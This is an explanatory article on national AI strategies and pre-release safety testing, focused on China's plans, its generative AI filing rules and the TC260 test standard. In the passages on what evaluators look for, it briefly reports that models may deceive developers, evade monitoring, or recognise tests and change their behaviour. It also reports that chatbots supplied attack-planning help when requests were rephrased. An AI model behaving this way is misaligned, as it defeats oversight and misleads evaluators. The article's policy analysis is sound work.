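# National AI strategies and safety testing before release

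## What a national AI strategy is and what a testing requirement must specify

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals, priorities and tasks for a country's development of artificial intelligence (AI). It may also be called a plan, roadmap or policy framework. Pre-release testing checks an AI model for dangerous abilities or failures before its developer offers it to the public. It matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time. A government may want both a strong AI industry and some proof that the industry's most powerful models are safe, but a strategy that promotes the industry does not necessarily require that proof.

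Most accounts treat Canada's 2017 strategy as the first, and China and Finland published theirs the same year. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) counted 95 countries with a strategy by the end of 2025. They included only documents that deal strictly with AI and cover a whole country, which excludes digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for a single sector. They coded 74 strategies available in English. Support for national research appears in 71 of these, ethical use of AI in 68 and building national capacity in 61. Fewer than 30 focus on legislation or regulation. The coding recorded only whether a theme was present, so a sentence on ethics counted as much as a chapter. "Regulation" also covers much more than model testing.

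### What a strategy is for

*Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank handbook for policy makers (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025), distinguishes a strategy, which sets out a high-level vision and priorities, from policy, which turns them into specific rules and initiatives. In a typical strategy, a government first states national goals, such as economic growth or a leading place in research. It also promises money for computing centres, university posts or grants to firms, and assigns tasks to ministries, sometimes with deadlines. Companies and investors use the strategy to judge where public contracts and future regulation are likely to appear.

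Many of the commitments in a national AI strategy bind even the government only loosely. According to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), fewer than half of EU member states have a dedicated budget for their AI strategy, and few have commissioned outside evaluations or report regularly to the public. If a ministry can miss its own targets without consequence, developers have little reason to worry about breaching a safety provision in the same document.

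A country can regulate AI without a national strategy. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya note that some governments use sector rules, codes of conduct and executive orders instead. The lack of a strategy is therefore not evidence that a country has no tests.

### Strategies, laws, standards and agreements

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) describes a common division of policy instruments into three types: regulatory instruments establish rules and standards, economic ones work through financial incentives, and soft ones work through information and voluntary action. A government can announce all three types in a strategy without creating any legal duty. A developer about to release a model therefore needs to know whom each document binds and what happens if they breach it.

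| Document | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | Government or ministry | Ministries and agencies, for the most part politically; usually no company | Criticism, a missed target, a revised plan |
| Statute | Legislature | Everyone within its scope | The fines, orders or court proceedings for which it provides |
| Regulation | Ministry or agency, using a power that a statute grants | Everyone within its scope, up to the limits of that power | Usually the penalties in the parent statute |
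| Technical standard | Standards body, with experts and firms | Nobody, until a law or contract demands compliance | Loss of a certificate or contract, or the penalties of the law that refers to it |
| Voluntary agreement | Government and company | The parties, as far as the terms go | Often only bad publicity or the end of cooperation |

These documents depend on one another. A strategy may instruct a ministry to draft a bill, the resulting statute may leave the details to a regulation, and the regulation may refer to a technical standard for the test method. A reader who finds the word "testing" in a strategy has to check each of these to learn whether any developer must act.

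Voluntary agreements can produce real tests, and sometimes give a government access that no law grants it. That access lasts only while the developer, and any government with influence over the developer, allow it. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two American companies might not give their new models to Britain's AI Security Institute. The American government had asked developers to hold models back but later dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

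### What evaluators look for

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Red teaming is a type of safety evaluation in which people or programs try to make the model fail or do harm. Before a release, evaluators may test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how strong its safeguards are, or whether it produces prohibited content. A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others.

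Tests for dangerous capabilities concentrate on a few areas. In cybersecurity, evaluators check whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In biology and chemistry, they check whether it gives real help to someone who wants to make a weapon. For loss of control, they check whether it deceives its developers, evades monitoring or acts outside its instructions. In each area they are trying to measure the most the model can do, which refusals can hide. They therefore prefer to test a "helpful-only" version, one not trained to refuse, with the filters around it switched off.

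A test of safeguards, by contrast, must leave refusals, filters and account bans in place while the evaluator tries to get past them. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office tested four public chatbots this way in spring 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), they got usable information for planning an attack from each in under 12 hours, though they ran too few trials to rank the chatbots.

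Content tests are simpler. The evaluator sends many prompts and compares the answers with a list of what the law or the developer's policy forbids. However, a model can easily pass these tests without reliably withholding forbidden material. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes research from November 2026 in which Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model may refuse a blunt request but supply the same material after a user rephrases the request over several turns.

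Every type of evaluation also faces the problem that some models can now tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* summarises this finding from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A pass may therefore show little beyond how the model behaves when tested.

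### Who tests, and with what access

Much testing is still done inside the companies that develop the models. A developer has the model first and knows it best, but also has a commercial interest in the model passing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy, since replaced, under which the chief executive and a second company officer decided whether a model fell below the company's own danger thresholds and whether to deploy it. The arrangement may have worked well, but an outsider could not tell from the policy alone. Assurance is evidence that a system meets a stated safety standard, and it carries more weight when someone outside the company has checked it.

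A third party that the developer hires or invites could do the checking. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four such evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, as needed. This access is unusually deep, but OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed the terms.

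The other is a government institute, which can draw on secret knowledge about weapons that no private tester has. Its weak points are funding and political independence. The American institute, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and now CAISSI, has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

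Whoever does the testing, the result depends heavily on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths:

- With black-box access, the evaluator can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, and the ability to fine-tune it, which means to train it further on the evaluator's own data.
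- White-box access opens the model fully, including its internal activations and the gradients that steer its training.

Evaluators with limited access to a model can miss dangers. No evaluator can send enough prompts to cover everything a user might type, so prompting alone can miss a hidden ability or a rare trigger. Fine-tuning can reveal such an ability. Limited time has a similar effect. Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, while the longest evaluations run past 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or re-run failed tests, and find mainly the obvious problems.

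Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access and time. Deep access raises the risk that trade secrets or the model itself will leak, and long evaluations take up staff and can delay a launch. During a long evaluation, the developer may also keep changing the model and release a different version from the one evaluators tested.

### Six questions for a testing requirement

A testing requirement is a rule that obliges a developer to test a model, or to have someone else test it, with consequences for failing to do so. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that most of the 24 countries it reviewed are better prepared in institutions than in technical safety and evaluation. A workable requirement has to answer six questions. If it leaves any of them open, a developer can formally comply without meeting the rule's purpose.

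1. Which models? Without a clear scope, the developer can decide that its strongest model falls outside the rule.
2. Who tests? If any tester will do, the developer can examine its own model and vouch for the result.
3. When, and with what access? If the rule fixes neither, a few days of prompting will do, or a test after launch.
4. Against what standard? If nobody has fixed which abilities to look for and what level is dangerous, the developer can pick an easy test or set the pass mark after seeing the score.
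5. What follows a failure? The options include stronger safeguards, restrictions on use and postponement of the release. If the rule prescribes none of them, the developer can write down the failure and release the model anyway.
6. With what legal force? If no authority can impose a fine or stop a release, a developer that ignores the rule risks only its reputation.

### Compute thresholds

Many attempts to answer the first question rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. The threshold refers to the total FLOP used in training, which is different from FLOP per second, a measure of a chip's speed.

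For the common type of language model, engineers estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. The factor of 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with one trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 3.3 × 10^13, or 2×10^26 FLOP. On 50,000 chips that each sustain 4×10^14 operations per second, the run would last a little under four months.

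Such a number is appealing because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, and even before training starts. The World Internet Conference's report instead defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold, because the frontier moves. But a legal duty based on capability alone is circular, because someone has to test the model to find out whether the duty to test applies.

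Compute is a rough guide to danger. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less training, and a model can also gain ability after training if it has more time to reason over each answer. Rule-makers must also decide whether later fine-tuning counts towards the total compute. A threshold that once covered only a handful of models may eventually cover many ordinary ones. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to an International AI Safety Report estimate cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A compute threshold works better as a first filter than as a final judgment of risk, and a rule can combine it with other criteria, such as the developer's revenue.

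### An example model

A hypothetical model makes it easier to compare countries' requirements. Its developer, which has annual revenue of more than $500 million, has trained it with 2×10^26 FLOP and plans to release it to the public next month. Countries differ in what must happen before the release.

At first the company will offer the model as a hosted service. Users will send prompts to the company's computers, and the company can add filters, suspend accounts or take the model offline. Later it will publish the weights, the file that contains the model's parameters, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the copies after that, and users can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. A test of the hosted service with its safeguards in place therefore gives little assurance about the downloadable version. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for testing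 a downloadable model. An evaluation of 20 business days would also take up nearly the whole month before launch.

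## What China's 2017 plan and its successors say about safety evaluation

China's State Council, the national cabinet, released its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017. The government's goal was to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also includes a passage on how the state should supervise and evaluate AI. Three later documents also cover this subject: the industry ministry's action plan for 2018–2020, the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 and the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026. All four mention evaluating AI products or models, but none requires developers to test a model before releasing it.

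### Targets with and without numbers

The State Council divided its goals into three steps, ending in 2020, 2025 and 2030. In DigiChina's English *Full Translation* (2017), each step has a phrase about rules and two figures, in renminbi (RMB), for the size of the industry.

| By | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
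| 2025 | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB | First laws, norms and policy systems, and "the formation of AI security assessment and control capabilities" |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB | More comprehensive laws, norms and policy systems |

The plan's 2025 safety target is harder to check than its target for the core industry, where statisticians can measure output against 400 billion RMB if they agree on which firms to count. The safety target calls for "assessment and control capabilities", which could mean a laboratory with a few specialists or a national system that examines every major model. The State Council did not specify which. The target also covers only what China will be able to do, so the government could meet it without requiring any company to hand over a model.

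In January 2026, just after the deadline, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute, wrote that defences against AI risks were still at an exploratory stage and that testing was becoming harder. The assessment appears in the preface to its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). This does not prove that China missed its target, since the State Council never defined success. CAICT also had a reason to stress unfinished work, because it was presenting its own framework for industry. Still, its description does not suggest a mature national system for assessing models.

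### The passage on supervision and evaluation

The detail behind the 2025 target is in Part V of the plan, which lists six "guarantee measures" to support AI development. The first three cover laws and ethics, tax relief and open data, and standards and patents. The fourth, Part V(4), is a single paragraph on a system for supervising and evaluating AI.

In the 2017 plan, the State Council first calls for research on how AI affects national security and the protection of secrets, and for an early-warning monitoring mechanism. It also says officials should forecast where the technology is going and pay more attention to risk.

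The 2017 plan's priorities for safety evaluation are employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. Neither corresponds to the dangers that evaluators now look for in frontier models, such as help with weapons or evasion of monitoring. The State Council wrote the plan five years before ChatGPT, with other products in mind. In Part V(1), on law and ethics, it singled out self-driving vehicles and service robots as fields where officials should speed up work on safety rules.

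The main regulatory provision in Part V(4) is a two-tier structure in which designers answer for a system's design and authorities supervise its application. Together, the tiers are meant to cover "the whole process" of algorithm design, product development and use. This is the closest the plan comes to testing before release, because authorities who supervise product development see a product before the public does. But the clause does not require developers to stop at any point and wait for a test result.

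The State Council then calls for self-discipline by companies, backed by heavier punishment for data abuse, privacy violations and actions contrary to "moral ethics". That list does not include releasing a model without testing it, although an official could perhaps stretch "moral ethics" to cover a reckless release. The State Council also calls for more cybersecurity research and better protection of AI products against attack.

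Testing appears only in the last few lines. The State Council wants evaluation to cover complexity, risk, uncertainty, potential economic impact and interpretability (how well people can understand why a system produced a given output). It asks for "systematic testing methods", a set of indicators and a cross-domain test platform, which could examine systems from different fields, such as medicine and transport. The platform should "promote AI security certification" and the assessment of key performance. The word "promote" better fits voluntary certification, which companies would seek when it helps them sell, but certification might later become a condition of sale.

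Measured against the six questions for a testing requirement, Part V(4) offers material for several answers and completes none.

| Question | What Part V(4) contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | "AI products and systems" | Any threshold of size, ability or use |
| Who tests? | A cross-domain test platform | Who runs it, and whether developers may test their own products |
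| When, and with what access? | Supervision from design to application | Any deadline before release, and any right to examine a model's internals |
| Against what standard? | Five subjects, including risk and interpretability | Which results count as dangerous |
| What follows a failure? | Punishment for abuse of data, privacy violations and unethical conduct | Any consequence of failing or skipping a test |
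| With what legal force? | Instructions to governments and ministries | Any duty on a developer to test |

Because of the gap in the standard, even a willing developer would not know whether it may release a model that an evaluator reported to be complex, uncertain and hard to interpret. Companies may also end up helping to write the tests, because the State Council gives them the primary role in developing standards for commercial products, under the plan's basic principle that the market should dominate.

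### Who was to carry it out

The State Council issued the plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), with a short cover notice. In the Chinese text, the State Council addresses the notice to provincial governments, ministries and agencies directly under it, but not to companies, and tells these bodies to implement the plan conscientiously.

Part VI then assigns the work. A leading small group for science and technology reform, one of the bodies through which China's top leadership coordinates ministries, was to direct the whole effort and promote AI legislation. The Ministry of Science and Technology was to open an AI Plan Implementation Office to put the plan into practice. A committee of advisers would study long-term questions and assess major policy decisions.

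For each task, officials had to name a responsible unit, set a schedule and write annual plans. Reviewers would assess progress every year and at an intermediate stage, and the government could adjust the plan as the technology changed. These reviews show whether agencies have done their work, so an agency could pass one by publishing a test method even if no developer used it.

The choice of a science ministry also affected what was likely to follow, because a ministry that funds research is well placed to pay for new test methods but has much less power to stop a company from launching a product. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Paul Triolo and Graham Webster attribute the plan to a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. They add that the leading group sometimes competed with the group above the Cyberspace Administration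 of China, the internet regulator. When China later introduced a filing procedure for generative AI services, it assigned the filings to that regulator.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, which makes these documents harder to translate into English. Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, define safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm. CSET explains in a note to its translations that its translators choose "safety", "security" or both at their discretion.

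DigiChina's translators used "security" throughout Part V(4). On the discussion forum LessWrong, the user fortyeridania (2017) posted a link to the analysis by Creemers and colleagues, and the computer engineer Wei Dai replied with his own translation of the passage. He objected that the first translators had always written "security" instead of choosing the word to fit the context. He kept "security" for national security and cybersecurity, and wrote "safety" in most other places. He changed the heading's "AI security supervision and evaluation system" to "AI safety supervision and evaluation system", "security certification" to "safety certification", and "secure and controllable" to "safe and controllable".

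The first version may suggest a state protecting itself against spies, hackers and leaks. The second reads more like a programme for checking whether AI systems could cause harm without an attacker. The Chinese passage supports a mixture of the two. It opens with national security and secrets, which suggest enemies, but it also covers employment, ethics and interpretability, which have little to do with them. The same translation choice affects the 2025 target, which Wei Dai did not retranslate. By his reasoning, "security assessment" there could equally well be "safety assessment".

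Wei Dai also divided one sentence differently from DigiChina. In DigiChina's translation, the evaluation of AI research and development should cover complexity, risk, uncertainty and other subjects, and a separate sentence mentions testing methods without saying what they should test. In Wei Dai's translation, the state should develop "systematic testing methods and benchmark systems" for those same subjects. His reading is closer to a modern safety evaluation because the tests would measure risk. DigiChina's allows a looser review, in which officials study a field of research without testing a product.

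In Part V(1), the State Council lists "robot alienation" among the common international problems that China should study. Wei Dai explained that the Chinese term usually refers to Marx's theory of alienation, and guessed that the drafters might have meant robots that develop values alien to ours. Another commenter passed on a friend's suggestion that it meant people who lose their jobs to robots. It is unclear from the text whether the drafters were referring to uncontrolled AI, which would make this an early official mention of it, or to unemployment.

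For a developer, however, the translation changes only the subject of a possible test. Neither English version contains an obligation to take one.

### The industry ministry's action plan

Within five months of the State Council's 2017 plan, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued a three-year action plan for 2018–2020 to carry out part of it. The action plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), states that it implements both the 2017 plan and "Made in China 2025", a programme for upgrading manufacturing.

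The ministry set precise targets for 2020. Medical imaging systems should have false negative rates below 1 percent and false positive rates below 5 percent. Facial recognition should identify people correctly more than 90 percent of the time in complex moving scenes. Translation between Chinese and English should exceed 85 percent accuracy, and the camera mounts on consumer drones should hold steady to within 0.005 degrees. These targets all concern how well a product works, and none gives a level of danger at which a company should hold a product back.

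The ministry wanted an "AI product evaluation system" to assess how intelligent, reliable and safe key products and services are. Officials should "build a third-party pilot testing platform" by 2020 and offer evaluation services on it. The stated purpose was to raise product quality. A separate item on cybersecurity provided for a platform with basic capabilities for testing and evaluation, sharing threat information, and emergency response. It gave smart cars and smart homes as examples of what to protect.

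The phrase "third-party" goes beyond the 2017 text by partly specifying who does the testing. The ministry did not require companies to use the third party. It used the verbs "support", "encourage" and "promote", and relied on public funds, test environments, insurance subsidies and demonstration projects. A maker of service robots could ignore the testing platform and at worst lose some of that support.

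### AI Plus

By August 2025, when the State Council issued its opinions on the "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative, usually called AI Plus, China had introduced rules for generative AI services that included safety assessments and filing. In China, such "opinions" are policy guidance from a higher body to lower ones, and the State Council again addressed them to provincial governments and ministries. They promote the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The main targets are for adoption. New smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) should reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030.

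Three numbered items in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) concern evaluation. Under item 7, on model abilities, officials should "establish and improve model capability assessment systems" to help developers improve their models. A model that writes excellent software would score well on such an assessment, but the same result could worry an evaluator checking whether it can attack computers.

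Item 13 of the opinions, on policy and regulation, ends with the sentence "Optimize AI-related security assessment and filing management systems." The word "optimize" implies that such systems already exist, and it can mean stricter checks, quicker approval or both. In the same item, the State Council calls for progress on AI legislation. In item 10, it also calls for better arrangements for trial and error in applying AI, with some tolerance of faults.

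The fullest treatment of risk is in item 14. The State Council names three sources of risk: opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. It asks for "forward-looking assessment, monitoring, and handling" and systems of "AI technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Management should be "categorized and graded", which implies closer attention to riskier systems, but the item contains no categories or grades. Much of this work could happen after release. For example, a monitoring centre could warn of a new type of fraud without access to an unreleased model.

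None of these items assigns a duty to developers. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, coordinates the work, and regions and departments adapt it to local conditions. The word *anquan* can mislead here too, since another part of the opinions, on "safety and security governance", is about using AI for disaster prevention, policing and workplace safety rather than evaluating AI.

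### The 15th Five-Year Plan

A five-year plan covers all of China's economic and social policy, so AI is only one subject among many. The National People's Congress, the legislature, approved the 15th plan, for 2026–2030, on 12 March 2026, which gives it more political standing than a cabinet opinion. Xinhua, the state news agency, released the full text the next day. According to its opening lines, the plan sets priorities for government work and provides "guidance and regulation for the conduct of social actors", in EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. A reader could take "social actors" to include companies as well as ministries, but the phrase doesn't specify which tests a developer should run.

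The commitment to evaluation is in Chapter 12, which concerns the supply of computing power, algorithms and data: "A comprehensive system for evaluating model capabilities will also be established and improved." As in AI Plus, the commitment appears in a passage about improving models, after calls for research into more efficient training and for exploring "pathways towards general AI". The government thus plans to explore much more capable systems, but the passage does not connect evaluation with their dangers.

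China's 15th Five-Year Plan says more about AI safety than earlier plans did. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an analysis in a newsletter on AI safety in China, the 14th plan had only a brief reference to faster innovation in AI safety technology. In the 15th, the government promises to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments, and to promote "full AI lifecycle risk management" with "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". Testing before release would fit this wording, since a lifecycle begins before release. The only specific dangers the newsletter found in the plan were "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches", which leaves out biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and loss of control.

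According to the newsletter, the language on monitoring and emergencies comes from remarks by President Xi Jinping at a Politburo study session in April 2025. Similar wording appeared in AI Plus in August 2025 and in the five-year plan in March 2026. Officials can infer from this repetition that the subject has the leadership's attention, but a promise to strengthen security assessments doesn't change what developers must do until the rules for those assessments are amended.

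In other reports to the same session of the legislature, the NDRC called for AI legislation and for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks, while the legislature's Standing Committee promised only to strengthen "legislative research". The newsletter concludes from this that a comprehensive AI law is not imminent, and that lawmakers are more likely to keep adding AI provisions to existing statutes, as they did when they revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025.

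### Aspiration or instruction

Analysts have long disagreed about how seriously to take such documents. Rogier Creemers, then at the Leiden Asia Centre, compared the 2017 plan to "a Santa's list of desiderata and objectives", with little on how to achieve them except by spending money. He thought the drafters had included some phrases only to calm rival parts of the bureaucracy. If he was right, a clause on safety certification may show only that some agency had asked for it. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, similarly called the latest five-year plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics".

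Creemers nevertheless warned against treating the plan as mere paperwork, because leaders put political capital into drafting such a document and considerable resources into carrying it out. On this reading, a plan takes effect through officials. The State Council names a task, a ministry turns it into an action plan or a set of standards, and provinces and cities write their own versions. If compliance must be mandatory, a regulator or the legislature must still draft a rule.

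The action plan from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) followed the State Council's plan in 2017. *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), from MIIT, the cyberspace office and other bodies, continued the work on standards by setting out how China should develop them for AI. On 31 July 2026, the government of Chongqing, a municipality in the south-west, sent its districts and departments an AI plan through 2030, drawn up under the national plans.

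Chongqing's plan also sets a precise target for adoption but only a vague one for safety. *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), from the Chongqing Municipal People's Government, says that by 2030 the core industries of the intelligent economy should exceed 250 billion yuan and adoption of new AI devices and agents should exceed 90 percent, the same figure as in AI Plus. The system for safety governance should by then be "basically" complete, a goal as vague as it was in national policy. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a follow-up to AI Plus translated by CSET, similarly combines a target of 1,000 benchmark enterprises with a general promise to improve safety and security governance.

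This matters because officials answer to the reviews that the plans prescribe. A reviewer can easily see that a mayor who reaches only 60 percent adoption has failed, but would find it hard to refute a mayor who describes a weak safety system as basically complete. The second reading therefore better explains how China's plans take effect, but it supports only the modest prediction that ministries told to build a safety system will probably produce something. The plan gives little indication of which models that system will cover or how strict it will be. The reading is also hard to disprove, because an analyst can credit almost any later rule to a plan that mentions nearly everything.

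Some commentators treat the plans as orders to companies. The trade publication OODA Loop described State Council opinions such as AI Plus as "directive roadmaps", with compliance expected from ministries, enterprises and research institutions. Chinese companies have reasons to follow the government's priorities, including grants, public contracts and good relations with regulators. These incentives can be strong, but they can promote testing only if companies know what testing is expected. A company that wanted to comply with item 14 of AI Plus would have to decide for itself what a "forward-looking assessment" contains.

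Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, suggests in the same DigiChina forum why the plans might leave such details out. She points to "trigger-based regulation", a term in the 15th Five-Year Plan's chapter on emerging and future industries. Under this approach, regulators let a technology develop and intervene quickly once a concrete risk appears. If she is right, the omission is deliberate, and strict rules could arrive at short notice. But the approach fits badly with pre-release testing, which is meant to find a danger before it causes harm. The filing procedure for generative AI is evidence that Chinese regulators do not always wait for a concrete risk to appear before they act.

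### The example model under the plan alone

If only the 2017 plan applied, the developer of the example model could open its hosted service to the Chinese public next month without any test. The plan has no compute threshold and imposes no extra duties based on the developer's revenue. The developer would not have to notify the AI Plan Implementation Office, give anyone access to the model or obtain a certificate. It could ask for an evaluation on a state-supported platform, if one was operating and could test this kind of model, but a bad result would not require it to delay the launch.

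The later documents add no duties of their own. In its AI Plus opinions, the State Council seeks to "optimize" filing, but a provider's duty to file comes only from the separate rules on generative AI services.

A developer could also publish a model's weights freely. Open-source sharing is one of the 2017 plan's basic principles, and the State Council supports open models, tools and datasets in AI Plus. Neither document contains an extra check for downloadable models.

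## How China tests AI services before they open to the public

Under China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a company must assess the safety of a chatbot or image generator and file it with the authorities before opening it to the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the regulation with six other government bodies in July 2023, and it took effect that August. A national standard describes the test, which mostly covers the content a model produces and barely covers what the model could help someone do.

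Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished drafting its rules, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The companies released several major products once the rules were in force.

### Which services must file

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply only to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes are exempt as long as they develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Without filing, a bank can therefore give its staff an internal chatbot, and a laboratory can train and study a model of any size.

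Article 17 requires the safety assessment and filing only for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. These criteria come from older internet rules, and a general public chatbot clearly meets them. A program that only converts engineering drawings for paying firms has a better case for arguing that the requirements don't apply.

The duty to file depends on a service's audience, not on the model's abilities. The provider of a weak chatbot with millions of users must file, but the provider of a model that can design a pathogen need not if only twenty scientists inside one company use it.

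### From self-assessment to filing number

In practice, filing takes four steps:

1. The provider tests its model and service against the national standard and writes a safety assessment report.
2. It sends the report to the cyberspace office of its province, with supporting material such as the user agreement, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
3. The provincial office checks the documents, may try the service itself, and can ask for corrections.
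4. The CAC in Beijing reviews the application. If it agrees, it gives the service a filing number and adds it to a public list.

A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed can usually go through a lighter procedure, called registration, that involves only the provincial office.

Article 17 of the Interim Measures does not explicitly require providers to complete the filing before they open a service, and the algorithm rules it refers to allow ten working days after launch. The cyberspace offices nevertheless expect providers of generative AI to complete the filing first. Testing before release therefore depends partly on administrative practice, which the regulator could tighten or relax without a new regulation.

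If a provider breaks the rules, the authorities first apply the penalties in China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, under Article 21. Where those laws have no suitable provision, officials can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If the service is offered from abroad, Article 20 allows the CAC to have it blocked by technical means.

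How often this happens is less clear. A 2025 report by Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, described enforcement as "campaign-style" and "selective and uneven", according to *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on AI treaties. A small unfiled service might run undisturbed until the next campaign, but one from a well-known developer probably would not.

### The test in the national standard

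National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts China's cybersecurity standards, first set out the test in a technical document, TC260-003, published in February 2024. The document is for providers carrying out safety assessments, according to the scope in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It later became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

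The letters "GB/T" mark a recommended standard, so ignoring it carries no penalty in itself. Providers have reason to follow it because of the filing procedure, which the drafters name as one of its uses. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, written about an earlier draft, likewise explains that the Interim Measures govern the services and the technical requirements supply the practical detail. A provider that disregards the standard would have to persuade a reviewer that another test was as good.

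Companies that take the test helped to write it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it too.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Its appendix on assessment methods sets a minimum number of test questions for each.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
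|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Incitement to subvert state power, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to physical or mental health | 20 |
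| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The whole bank must contain at least 2,000, so whoever compiles it can choose the subjects of the other 870. Two smaller banks test refusals.

| Test | Size of bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | At least 2,000 questions | At least 1,000 questions with answers checked by people, and at least 1,000 with answers checked by software | At least 90 percent of answers free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
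| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | The model refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | The model refuses no more than 5 percent |

Only the 90 percent figure appears in the main text of the standard. The two refusal rates are in the appendix, which is labeled "for reference". On refusals, the main text requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others.

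The last test prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses to answer anything sensitive. A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese history, for example, would do very well on the content test but fail this one. The questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, occupation and health.

The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing. The 90 percent figure therefore applies to the model without its output filter, which can still catch some bad answers before users see them. This tests the model itself more directly than a trial of the finished chatbot would. It does not test a "helpful-only" version, because the model keeps the refusals it learned in training.

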